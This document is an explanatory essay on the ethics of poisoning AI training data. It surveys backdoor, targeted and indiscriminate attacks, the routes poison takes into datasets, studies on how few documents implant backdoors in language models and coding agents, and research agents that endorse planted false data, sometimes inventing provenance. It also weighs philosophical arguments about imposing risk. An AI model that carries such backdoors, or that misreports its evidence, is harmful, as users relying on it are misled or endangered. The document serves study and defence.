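# The ethics of training-data poisoning: integrity, trust and fairness in AI systems

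## What data poisoning is, and what it is not

Data poisoning is the deliberate adding, altering or removing of training data to change how an AI system trained on it behaves. The poisoned system may make more mistakes overall, get one particular thing wrong, or work normally until someone shows it a prearranged signal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known example to 2006, when researchers misled a program that was learning to recognise computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. The subject now matters beyond computer security, because systems that learn from data help to read medical scans, steer cars and sort loan applications, and a poisoned one can harm people who do not know it exists.

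Taken literally, the definition above is too broad. A developer who adds courteous answers to the training data to make a chatbot courteous is also changing data to change behaviour, but nobody would call that poisoning. A poisoner works against the purposes of the people who build the model, usually without their knowledge.

### How a model learns from examples

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training program sets these values using examples, instead of a person writing rules by hand. It gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this with more examples, millions or billions of times. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, usually learns from labeled examples, such as a photograph marked "cat".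 A language model can learn from text without labels, because the training program hides the next word and has the model predict it.

A hypothetical spam filter that only counts words shows why a few examples can matter so much. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 100 of its training emails, of which 90 are legitimate and 10 are spam. The filter estimates that an email containing the word has a 10% chance of being spam. An attacker then sends 300 junk emails containing the word, and the recipients correctly mark them as spam. The spam count rises to 310 out of 400 and the estimate to 77.5%, so genuine invoices start to land in the junk folder.

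The attacker in this example never touched the filter's code, and every label was correct. If the filter had learned from a million emails, the attacker would have supplied only about 0.03% of them, but 75% of those relevant to the word "invoice". Modern neural networks do not keep counts like this, and it is much harder to trace what they learn from an example. Still, when few examples are relevant to a question, a small number of planted ones can determine what the model learns about it.

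Large models usually learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large and mixed body of data, much of it text or pictures from the web. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task using much less data. For a chatbot, people write sample answers for it to imitate, then compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model to score answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

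Different people can poison the pretraining and fine-tuning stages. By one estimate, a language model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of its computing budget. No staff could read that much, so developers collect pages from strangers and filter them by machine. Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people and gets closer attention, but each item has more influence on the model. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden behaviour in a pretrained model survived fine-tuning and even additional safety training.

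### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks

An indiscriminate attack makes a model worse across the board, ideally for the attacker so bad that people stop using it. In the spam-filter attack of 2008, researchers wrote junk emails containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. After training on these emails, the filter began to flag ordinary correspondence too. The made-up filter above is an example of the same attack with a single word. Such attacks are easy to notice because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, a large drop in accuracy shows up in developers' routine measurements.

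Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a small number of chosen cases while leaving its general performance intact. For example, an attacker could add photographs of a deadly mushroom, labelled as an edible species, to the training data of an app that identifies mushrooms. The app would still name hundreds of other species correctly and its average score would hardly change, but it would identify the deadly mushroom as edible. The target can also be a group. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker selects everyone who shares certain features and corrupts the model's predictions for all of them. Larger groups require more poisoned samples, so small groups are easier to attack.

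A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned samples and shows only when a certain cue, the trigger, is present. BadNets, the first published example (2017), pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen category. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that category. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, such as one that makes a chatbot drop its safety restrictions for anyone who types it.

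Backdoors require more work from the attacker, who must first reach the training data and then get the trigger in front of the finished model. But they are hard to notice. A developer who tests the model on ordinary inputs sees normal results, because none of those inputs contains the trigger. Researchers therefore report the usual accuracy alongside an attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

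Some definitions cover only this last kind. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a widely used register of attack techniques, describes vulnerabilities that lie dormant in a model until a trigger activates them. That fits BadNets but leaves out the spam filter and the mushroom app, which need no trigger. The broader NIST usage is better for ethical purposes, because whether a person misjudged by a model has been wronged does not depend on whether there was a trigger.

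### Who can put poison into the data

Anyone who publishes on the web may be supplying training data, but it was long unclear how a poisoner could make sure that a developer would collect a particular page. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this with datasets whose contents anyone can look up. One of them is LAION-400M, a collection for training image models. Its publishers distribute a list of about 400 million web addresses and captions, and everyone who uses the list downloads the pictures afresh. Some of those addresses are on domains whose registration has expired, so anyone who buys such a domain can choose which pictures later users download from it.

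By spending $60 a year on the expired domains that hosted the most pictures per dollar, a person could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2023, or about 40,000 pictures. The same sum would have bought control of the same share of COYO-700M, a larger dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of the pictures in a 2010 set of celebrity faces, compared with 0.7% of those in LAION-400M. COYO-700M was nonetheless open to the attack on the day of its release, because its makers had spent nearly a year gathering it and some of the domains they collected early had already expired.

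Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets but did not poison anyone's data. They returned an error message to every request for a picture and counted the visitors. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have tampered with. To test whether poisoning a very small share of a dataset would do any damage, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A variant meant to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

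The $60 is the price of access, and the evidence for what access can achieve comes from a separate laboratory test. Neither is evidence that anyone has poisoned a dataset this way. Carlini and colleagues searched for signs of such an attack, meaning domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found a single match in one older dataset, and it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. After their warning, six of the ten datasets adopted a check that compares each download with a digital fingerprint of the original. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper had no such check.

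Wikipedia can be poisoned in a different way. Its volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on complete copies of the site, which Wikipedia produces twice a month on a published schedule. A false statement added shortly before its page is copied stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. This matters because many models learn from Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, an influential early language model.

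In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. Since then some people have started deliberately feeding bad data to AI companies, among them artists who alter their own pictures. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the output of three tools used by opponents of generative AI. One is Poison Fountain, a service that gives AI companies' web crawlers normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors. The other two are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The researchers found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many training datasets draw on. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a finished pretraining dataset. Filters may not help much. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples had defects, yet 93.6% passed a standard cleaning procedure,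 almost the same rate as for genuine code (95.0%).

These figures show that hostile material gets into training data, but not that it has changed a model, and one stray page in FineWeb almost certainly has not. The tarpit page is also an unusual case of poisoning. Tarpits, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, exist to waste a collector's time and bandwidth, so whoever wrote the page may not have cared what a model would learn from it. Poison Fountain fits the definition more closely.

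Other people have more direct access to the training data. Companies buy or download datasets from suppliers, and a supplier who is dishonest or has been hacked can deliver poisoned data. Fine-tuning relies on paid or volunteer raters, sometimes in large numbers, who write sample answers and choose between pairs. A rater who consistently prefers the harmful answer whenever a certain word appears is building a backdoor. An employee with permission to edit the training data can simply alter it. Insiders are an obvious worry, but in all the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, the attackers were outsiders who sent material to systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them.

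### What separates poisoning from other failures

Data poisoning can usually be distinguished from other problems by whether someone meant to change the model and whether the tampering came before or after the model was trained.

Inherited bias is not data poisoning, because it lacks the intent to influence a model. LAION-400M contains racist slurs and ugly stereotypes because the web does, and a model that learns from it may reproduce them, but most of the people who wrote those pages were not thinking of AI. Similarly, a propagandist who writes a hundred false articles poisons a language model only if he writes them so that models will repeat the falsehood. If he writes them just to persuade human readers, a model that later learns from them has not been poisoned, though it may be just as wrong.

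Honest mistakes are also not poisoning, because they are not deliberate, and they usually do less damage. Tired workers mislabel pictures in many different ways, and large models cope well with a good deal of this random noise because the errors do not reinforce one another. Poisoned samples all push the model in the same direction, so a very small number of planted labels can compromise a dataset that would tolerate many careless ones.

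Intent is not visible in the data. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the attack. A pattern that links a sticker to a category could be sabotage, or one manufacturer might happen to put that sticker on its products. An investigator who finds that a hiring model marks down graduates of one college may be able to show that the training data caused it. To call it poisoning, the investigator also needs to know how the data got there, which requires some record of its provenance (where it came from and who has changed it).

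Evasion attacks are also not data poisoning, because they happen after the model has been trained. The attacker crafts an input that fools the finished model, for example by altering a stop sign so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit sign. To an observer this may look just like a backdoor, but an evasion attack exploits a weakness that was already in the model, while a backdoor is one the attacker put there. Securing the training data would have prevented only the backdoor.

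Researchers do not always keep the terms apart. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) present what they call a backdoor attack that needs no access to training data or parameters. Their program searches for changes to an image that a trained classifier treats differently for different demographic groups. They used these differences to turn a commercial-grade filter for indecent pictures into a crude detector of the demographic group a face belongs to. The attack is a hostile use of bias the classifier already had, not poisoning, since nobody planted anything. It is not a backdoor either, if a backdoor is something a model learned from poisoned samples.

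Prompt injection targets language models in use. Such a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a web page or an email, and an assistant that reads the text may carry out the instruction. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect normally ends once the text is removed and a new conversation begins.

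An attack can outlast a single session if the assistant keeps notes. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attacks in which someone gets an assistant to store an instruction or preference in its memory, where it affects later sessions. An attacker can also plant false documents among the sources an assistant searches before answering. Both attacks have lasting effects and are called poisoning, but neither changes the model's parameters. The owner can delete the bad note or false document. Removing the influence of data the model was trained on is much harder, and the only sure method is to retrain the model without that data.

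The same text can fall on both sides of this distinction. Suppose someone plants an instruction to mislead an assistant. If the company later trains its next model on stored conversations that contain the instruction, it becomes training data. Whether its author is then a poisoner again depends on what they intended.

Model poisoning is closely related to data poisoning, but the attacker directly changes the model's parameters or the code that produces them, and may then offer the altered model for others to download. The resulting backdoor can be identical to one created by poisoned data, but defenders have to look elsewhere for the cause because even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal it.

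### Was Tay poisoned?

The most famous supposed case of data poisoning is also one of the hardest to classify. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to talk like a young American woman and learn from the people who talked to it. Users tried to teach it racism. After about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets, Tay was posting Nazi slogans, and Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Vassilev and colleagues call this the first real-world poisoning attack, on the grounds that Tay updated itself from its conversations as they happened.

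Reporters at the time were less sure. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), which the Italian site Zeus News reposted, traced many of the nastiest tweets to users telling Tay "repeat after me", which made it repeat whatever came next, though the headline suggests learning. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned. In the magazine Reason, Walker (2016) blamed part of the trouble on bad programming but noted that Tay could also learn from its conversations.

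A tweet in which Tay merely echoed a user is not the product of poisoning. The user typed a command and the program carried it out, which is closer to prompt injection, if it is an attack on a learning system at all. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, attributes the echoing to a scripted rule left over from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot. It relies on a reconstruction of the rule by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral candidate, who worked from outside Microsoft. The inference is plausible, but it is still not publicly known whether Microsoft built the function in or Tay picked it up.

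The case for calling this poisoning rests on what Tay said when users weren't telling it to repeat their words. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a case study from MITRE's register of attacks on AI, describes the echo function as the means of the poisoning: each forced repetition added to the data from which Tay learned, until it used the same language unprompted with innocent users. Some of the tweets fit this account. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, without being told to repeat anything. But a reply like that could also have come from material that was in the system before the launch. Only Tay's training records from that day could show which explanation is right.

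Some users wanted to corrupt Tay, while others presumably wanted a shocking screenshot and did not care what the bot would say to the next person. Some of Tay's output was certainly not the result of poisoning and some of it probably was, but nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of each there was.

Two less famous incidents on NIST's list are clearer examples than Tay, because the attackers plainly aimed at what the system would learn next and no echo function was involved. At about the same time as Tay, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter so that their later malicious messages would get through. In the other incident, someone submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money) through a popular platform for sharing virus samples, and VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, began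 to misclassify that family.

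## What integrity means for a trained model

A trained model has integrity if its behaviour comes from the data and aims its makers intended, and not from covert tampering. When attackers retrain a spam filter, people eventually notice because the filter starts to make mistakes. Other poisoned models also lack integrity, but they make no more mistakes than clean ones in any test their developers are likely to run.

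### A good score is not enough

A tester can measure a model's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, without knowing the model's history, but integrity depends on that history. Imagine two translation programs that give identical output on a test and so get the same score. The first learned from documents its developer chose. A stranger slipped altered documents into the second program's training data, so it mistranslates one clause in any contract that names a certain company.

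A model can have integrity and still be inaccurate. If it was trained on too little data, it may be wrong half the time even though no one tampered with it. Integrity also doesn't make a model good. A program that spies on tenants exactly as its makers intended has integrity in this sense.

A poisoned model can score higher than a clean one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small chatbot model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 examples. In one version, 100 of the examples trained it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and it did so 96% of the time. This model got 75% of a set of easy science questions right, while a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples got 50%. The test had just 100 questions, and both models did much worse than the original (95%), partly because the fine-tuning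 data contained no multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that the poisoned model did better than the clean one because its training set was more varied. Still, a buyer who compared the two fine-tuned models by score would have picked the one with the backdoor.

Indiscriminate poisoning shows up in routine measurements. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared each with a matching model trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. If ε is the share of poisoned data, perplexity on clean text rose by a fraction of roughly C·ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Under smooth mathematical assumptions a should equal 2, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The fitted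 exponents were not whole numbers, and in a simplified model that the researchers could solve exactly, the exponent was below 2. That would make small amounts of poison more harmful than the smooth assumptions imply.

Poisoning training data is only one way to compromise a model's integrity. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could plant hidden behaviour in a capable model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons (the network's small computing units). Advanced AI agents were able to find the edits.

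### Objectivity when no data is neutral

A model's outputs are objective, in the modest sense needed here, if nobody has covertly manipulated them to serve someone's interest. A shopping assistant's outputs are not objective if a manufacturer has planted reviews in its training data to make it recommend the manufacturer's kettles. Banerjee, writing for a think tank's newsletter on computing policy, gives the political example of a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party because it learned from poisoned data.

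Critics of the word "integrity" will object that no training data is neutral. Somebody decides which web pages to keep, which languages to include and which kinds of answer raters should prefer. The web also over-represents people who have time to write on it. On this view, every model is already biased, so a poisoner adds another bias rather than corrupting an objective model.

The modest definition does not require a model to have no point of view, which the premise correctly rules out. Readers can allow for a newspaper's declared editorial line, but not for a secret payment to a columnist, even if the column is milder than the paper's usual opinions. Similarly, the size of a model's slant matters less than whose purpose it serves and whether the people relying on the answers could find out.

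The objection keeps some force where developers are secretive. If a company does not disclose what its model learned from, an outsider cannot easily tell whether an attacker planted a slant or the company chose it. A chatbot that its developer secretly trains to praise the developer's own products has integrity, because it behaves as its maker intended, but its outputs are not objective. A model can also lose integrity without becoming biased, as when a backdoor makes it produce nonsense that favours no one.

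Companies covertly distorted research long before AI. In the late 1960s the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "Doubt is our product". *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) describes the method common to the tobacco scandal and several later ones. Companies designed or funded research, had professional writers draft the papers, recruited academics to sign them and hid their own part. Scientists can honestly doubt a finding, but these papers were deceptive because readers mistook a company's case for independent research.

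### How little poison is enough

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This assumption was reassuring because larger models learn from more data, so an attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Few attackers could get that many into a training set.

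In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a computing budget. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. To test the effect of dilution, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean data. They ran each of the 24 resulting set-ups three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

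Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then a stretch of gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote normally on ordinary prompts and produced gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when the text is more random. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the writing was already visibly broken.

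The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few to give any of the models a reliable backdoor. The results for 250 documents show that the amount of clean data made almost no difference. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from charts that Anthropic published with its summary of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of poison | Rise in perplexity |
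|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The smallest model was affected least, although its share of poison was more than 20 times that of the largest, so percentages did not decide the outcome. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were close together.

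A plausible explanation is that, as with the word "invoice" in the spam filter, the poisoned documents supply nearly all the evidence about the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

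These results don't show that 250 web pages can corrupt every chatbot. Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety rules or put flaws in code. The largest model in the study was also small by 2026 standards. Attackers also have to get their documents into the training set. Anthropic considers this a greater obstacle than the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

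Getting poisoned text into pretraining data may be easier than it used to seem. Earlier work on access concentrated on a few sources such as Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining collection. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) followed text planted across many ordinary websites and found that it can get through realistic collection and filtering.

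### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Unlike the 72 models, chatbots and agents go through much more training after pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of further training in smaller experiments with other models. When they continued pretraining a backdoored model on clean data, its language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. In a fine-tuning experiment, about 100,000 clean examples brought a backdoor's success rate close to zero.

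They also imitated safety training by teaching models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. However, the researchers knew what the backdoor did and could train directly against it, an advantage that a developer who does not suspect a backdoor would lack.

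Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through a full sequence of training. It was meant to make an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then turned each into an agent that issues commands on a computer. The later training used only clean sample answers, human choices between answers, and practice tasks that a program could mark.

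The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of odd characters that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent, for example on a web page. The other was any file location containing the name "anthropic", which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. With the file-location trigger, the attack success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage of later training and 92.7% after the last. With the odd characters, the rates were 13.1% and 10.5%.

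A prompt counts as a success in these percentages if the agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but the rate for a single attempt is lower.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was worded. Documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a technical fact led to a 92.7% success rate, while sample conversations that demonstrated it led to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct what a model has learned as a fact. This makes the data harder to filter, because the more effective documents also look more ordinary.

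The attack needed far more than 250 documents. In this experiment, 0.1% of the data was about half a million documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, using the odd-character trigger, the success rate in the largest model fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, with one training run at each level. They did not test such small amounts with the more effective file-location trigger, so nobody yet knows how few documents a dangerous and durable backdoor requires, and the 2025 study's figure of 250 should not be assumed to apply.

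Hu and colleagues cite the study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that backdoors survive later training. But Souly and colleagues wrote that they had not tested realistic safety training, and the later training they did test mostly weakened the backdoor. The evidence for survival therefore comes more from the newer experiment, which used smaller models. Its success rate rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Three sizes are weak evidence for a forecast about models hundreds of times larger, and testing that forecast would take a much bigger training budget than theirs.

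### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These questions are unlikely to contain the trigger, and a few that did would hardly change the score. If the trigger appeared in one out of every 10,000 questions and always spoiled the answer, measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

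Benchmark scores can fail to reveal poisoning because the difference between a clean model and a poisoned one can be smaller than the ordinary variation in a clean model's scores. On a logic test, Souly and colleagues measured 23.0% for a clean copy of Pythia, compared with a published figure of 21.5%. Their copy with a backdoor scored 22.0%, between the two clean results. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Standard medical benchmarks have also failed to distinguish clean models from models that learned planted medical falsehoods.

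There are too many possible triggers for testers to find the right one by guessing. If the trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion candidates, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all. Trying a similar phrase seldom helps, since the poisoned Llama model behaved normally in 93% of cases when a phrase resembled its trigger. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if its answer is slightly slanted.

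A trigger can be something ordinary. The file locations in the experiment by Hu and colleagues are common inside one company and almost never appear elsewhere, so an outside tester might never use one, while the attacker's intended targets would use them every day.

Testers who have a copy of the model can examine its inner workings instead. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that watching a backdoored model's behaviour is rarely enough, because it behaves normally under almost all conditions. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's scanner looks for three measurable signs of how a trigger affects a model internally. AI News points out that the scanner needs the model's parameters and cannot repair a model it flags. Customers who can reach a model only over the internet therefore cannot use the scanner and have to take the model's integrity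 on trust.

### Poisoned materials for coding agents

Makers of specialised AI systems rarely train a model from scratch. They usually start from a downloaded fine-tuning dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model someone else has trained). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuned agent models on public sharing sites can contain behaviour that stays dormant until triggered, and classes this as an attack on integrity.

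In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents, which write and run software, to run an attacker's code or take other malicious actions. Such an agent can do damage before anyone reads its output, so people have less chance to notice a problem than they do with an ordinary chatbot.

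Careful inspection of a downloaded dataset may not reveal that it has been poisoned. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered 200 (1%) of the 20,000 examples used to fine-tune a model for programming. They wanted the model to include a package (a ready-made piece of software) with a slightly wrong name whenever it wrote a program to collect data from websites. An attacker could publish malicious software under that name. The attack worked 98% of the time, even though none of the altered examples was about collecting data from websites. A reviewer who checked every example on that subject would therefore have found nothing wrong.

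### When the model is clean and the evidence is not

An attacker can also plant false data where a model will look for evidence, without altering the model itself. Gyevnár and colleagues tested this on AI research agents, which take a question, search public collections for data, analyse it and write up their conclusions. The July 2026 study covered five subjects: hiring discrimination, immigration and birth rates in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation.

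For each subject, the researchers took a real dataset and made two false versions. One contradicted the real data's finding, and the other exaggerated it or distorted it in the opposite direction. For example, the Philadelphia records ended in mid-2018, and the researchers added invented ones up to 2024. The rate of stops of Black drivers in these added records fell steadily in one version and rose steadily in the other. Every false dataset came with a description supporting its conclusion.

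The researchers gave the work to three widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. One author made the false data, and another independently wrote the prompts, which didn't mention any dataset. They ran each combination of three agents, five subjects, two false versions and three prompt wordings five times, for a total of 450 runs. They kept the false data in private collections that looked public to the agents, so that it could not mislead anyone else.

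The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84% of the runs. In 223 runs (49.56%), the final report endorsed the false conclusion without caveat. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs. Gemini was misled most often, in 62.0% of its runs, followed by Claude at 55.3% and Codex at 31.3%. The two opposite versions succeeded about equally often, so an attacker could apparently choose the conclusion.

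Prompts that asked for a critical analysis led to fewer false conclusions because the agents happened to retrieve other data. The agents did not recognise more of the false data. Having the real dataset as well did not always protect them, since some agents criticised its methods and accepted the false one. Some also wrote that the false data came from a pre-registered study (one whose plan the scientists publish in advance), although its description did not say so.

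The researchers then tried two remedies in another 450 runs. An instruction to act as a rigorous and honest scientist still left 16.67% of runs with an unqualified false conclusion. A provenance audit reduced this to zero, although agents still used the false data in 40% of the audited runs. In the audit, the agent looked for papers that cited the dataset, compared it with related data and searched for statistical oddities, among other checks. The audit may work less well against a careful forger, since some of the most useful clues were crude, such as impossible values. The audit instructions also warned the agents about poisoning.

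Gyevnár and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed the attack in the real world. Their experiment ended with the agent's report, so it does not show how many scientists would have caught the error before publishing.

Gyevnár and colleagues call the method indirect data poisoning because the false data reaches the agent while it works, not during its training. Like planting false documents among an assistant's sources, it is not data poisoning in the strict sense, and the models kept their integrity. But their conclusions were not objective, because someone had covertly skewed them by choosing the evidence. The researchers warn that indirect poisoning can also lead to direct poisoning, because AI companies may collect the planted datasets from the web and train their next models on them.

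## Why poisoning is wrong, even when nothing has gone wrong yet

A backdoor can remain in a model for years without affecting any of its answers. Suppose a water company's engineers use an AI assistant to work out how much chlorine to add to the supply. A stranger has poisoned the assistant's training data so that it recommends ten times the right dose whenever a question contains a certain string of twelve letters. Nobody types the string. The assistant gives good answers for five years, and the company then replaces it without anyone discovering the backdoor.

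Most people would say that the stranger did something wrong. It is harder to say why, since everyone's water was fine.

### Four arguments against poisoning

The philosophical literature on risk, manipulation and the use of other people suggests four arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm: It is wrong to harm people without a good enough reason. Poisoning an AI system harms people who depend on it. So poisoning without a good enough reason is wrong.
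2. Risk: It is wrong to expose people to a danger they have not agreed to, unless something justifies it. Poisoning exposes people to the danger that the system will fail them, and nobody has asked them. So poisoning is wrong unless something justifies it.
3. Deception: It is wrong to trick people into doing what they would refuse to do if they knew the facts. A poisoner tricks developers into training a compromised model, and users into relying on it. So poisoning is wrong.
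4. Use: It is wrong to use people for one's own ends while denying them any chance to refuse. A poisoner does this to the people who collect the data and build the model. So poisoning is wrong.

None of these conclusions has to be absolute. Breaking a promise is wrong too, but people may break one to save a life.

The argument from harm explains most of what is bad about a successful attack, but its second premise is false in the case of the chlorine backdoor. Nobody drank bad water, and nobody was frightened, because nobody knew about the backdoor. Someone could sensibly reply that the stranger was just lucky and that we should judge actions by their likely results, but this replaces the argument from harm with the argument from risk.

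The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk illustrates the problem with judging decisions purely by their actual results. A bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a single very heavy load. Its managers decide not to reinforce it, and it holds. By that standard, the managers decided correctly, which few people would accept.

### Can a risk wrong someone it never hurts?

Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk. The obvious objection to the argument from risk is that a pure risk harms nobody, so nobody has grounds for complaint.

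Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses a standard counterexample in which a man plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The chamber turns out to be empty, and the sleeper never learns what happened. Smith argues that the man infringed the sleeper's rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state could punish him for it.

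Some philosophers answer the objection by arguing that risk is itself a harm. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk. Even a walker who misses every trap had fewer safe paths to choose from. Sebok, reviewing this argument for the legal site Jotwell in 2013, objected that such a risk "limits" a person's options only in a metaphorical sense. The chlorine backdoor supports Sebok's point, because it took away the engineers' freedom to ask questions containing one meaningless string, which none of them wanted to ask. It is more convincing to admit that the backdoor harmed nobody and to argue, as Smith does, that people also have a right against certain risks.

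It is hard to say which risks infringe people's rights. Driving a car slightly raises the chance that someone in the neighbourhood will die, and a right against every such increase would make ordinary life impossible. Setting a threshold, such as one in 500,000, below which a risk infringes nobody's rights does not seem to solve the problem. Suppose the roulette player picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of a death is one in 600,000, but it still seems clear that he may not pull the trigger.

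A threshold also has an odd result when many people share a risk. In an example that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives his one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping in the pond infringes anyone's rights. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river will harm at least one person is about 63%. A backdoor in a popular AI system is like the chemical in the river, because it may pose a tiny risk to each user but a large risk of hurting somebody.

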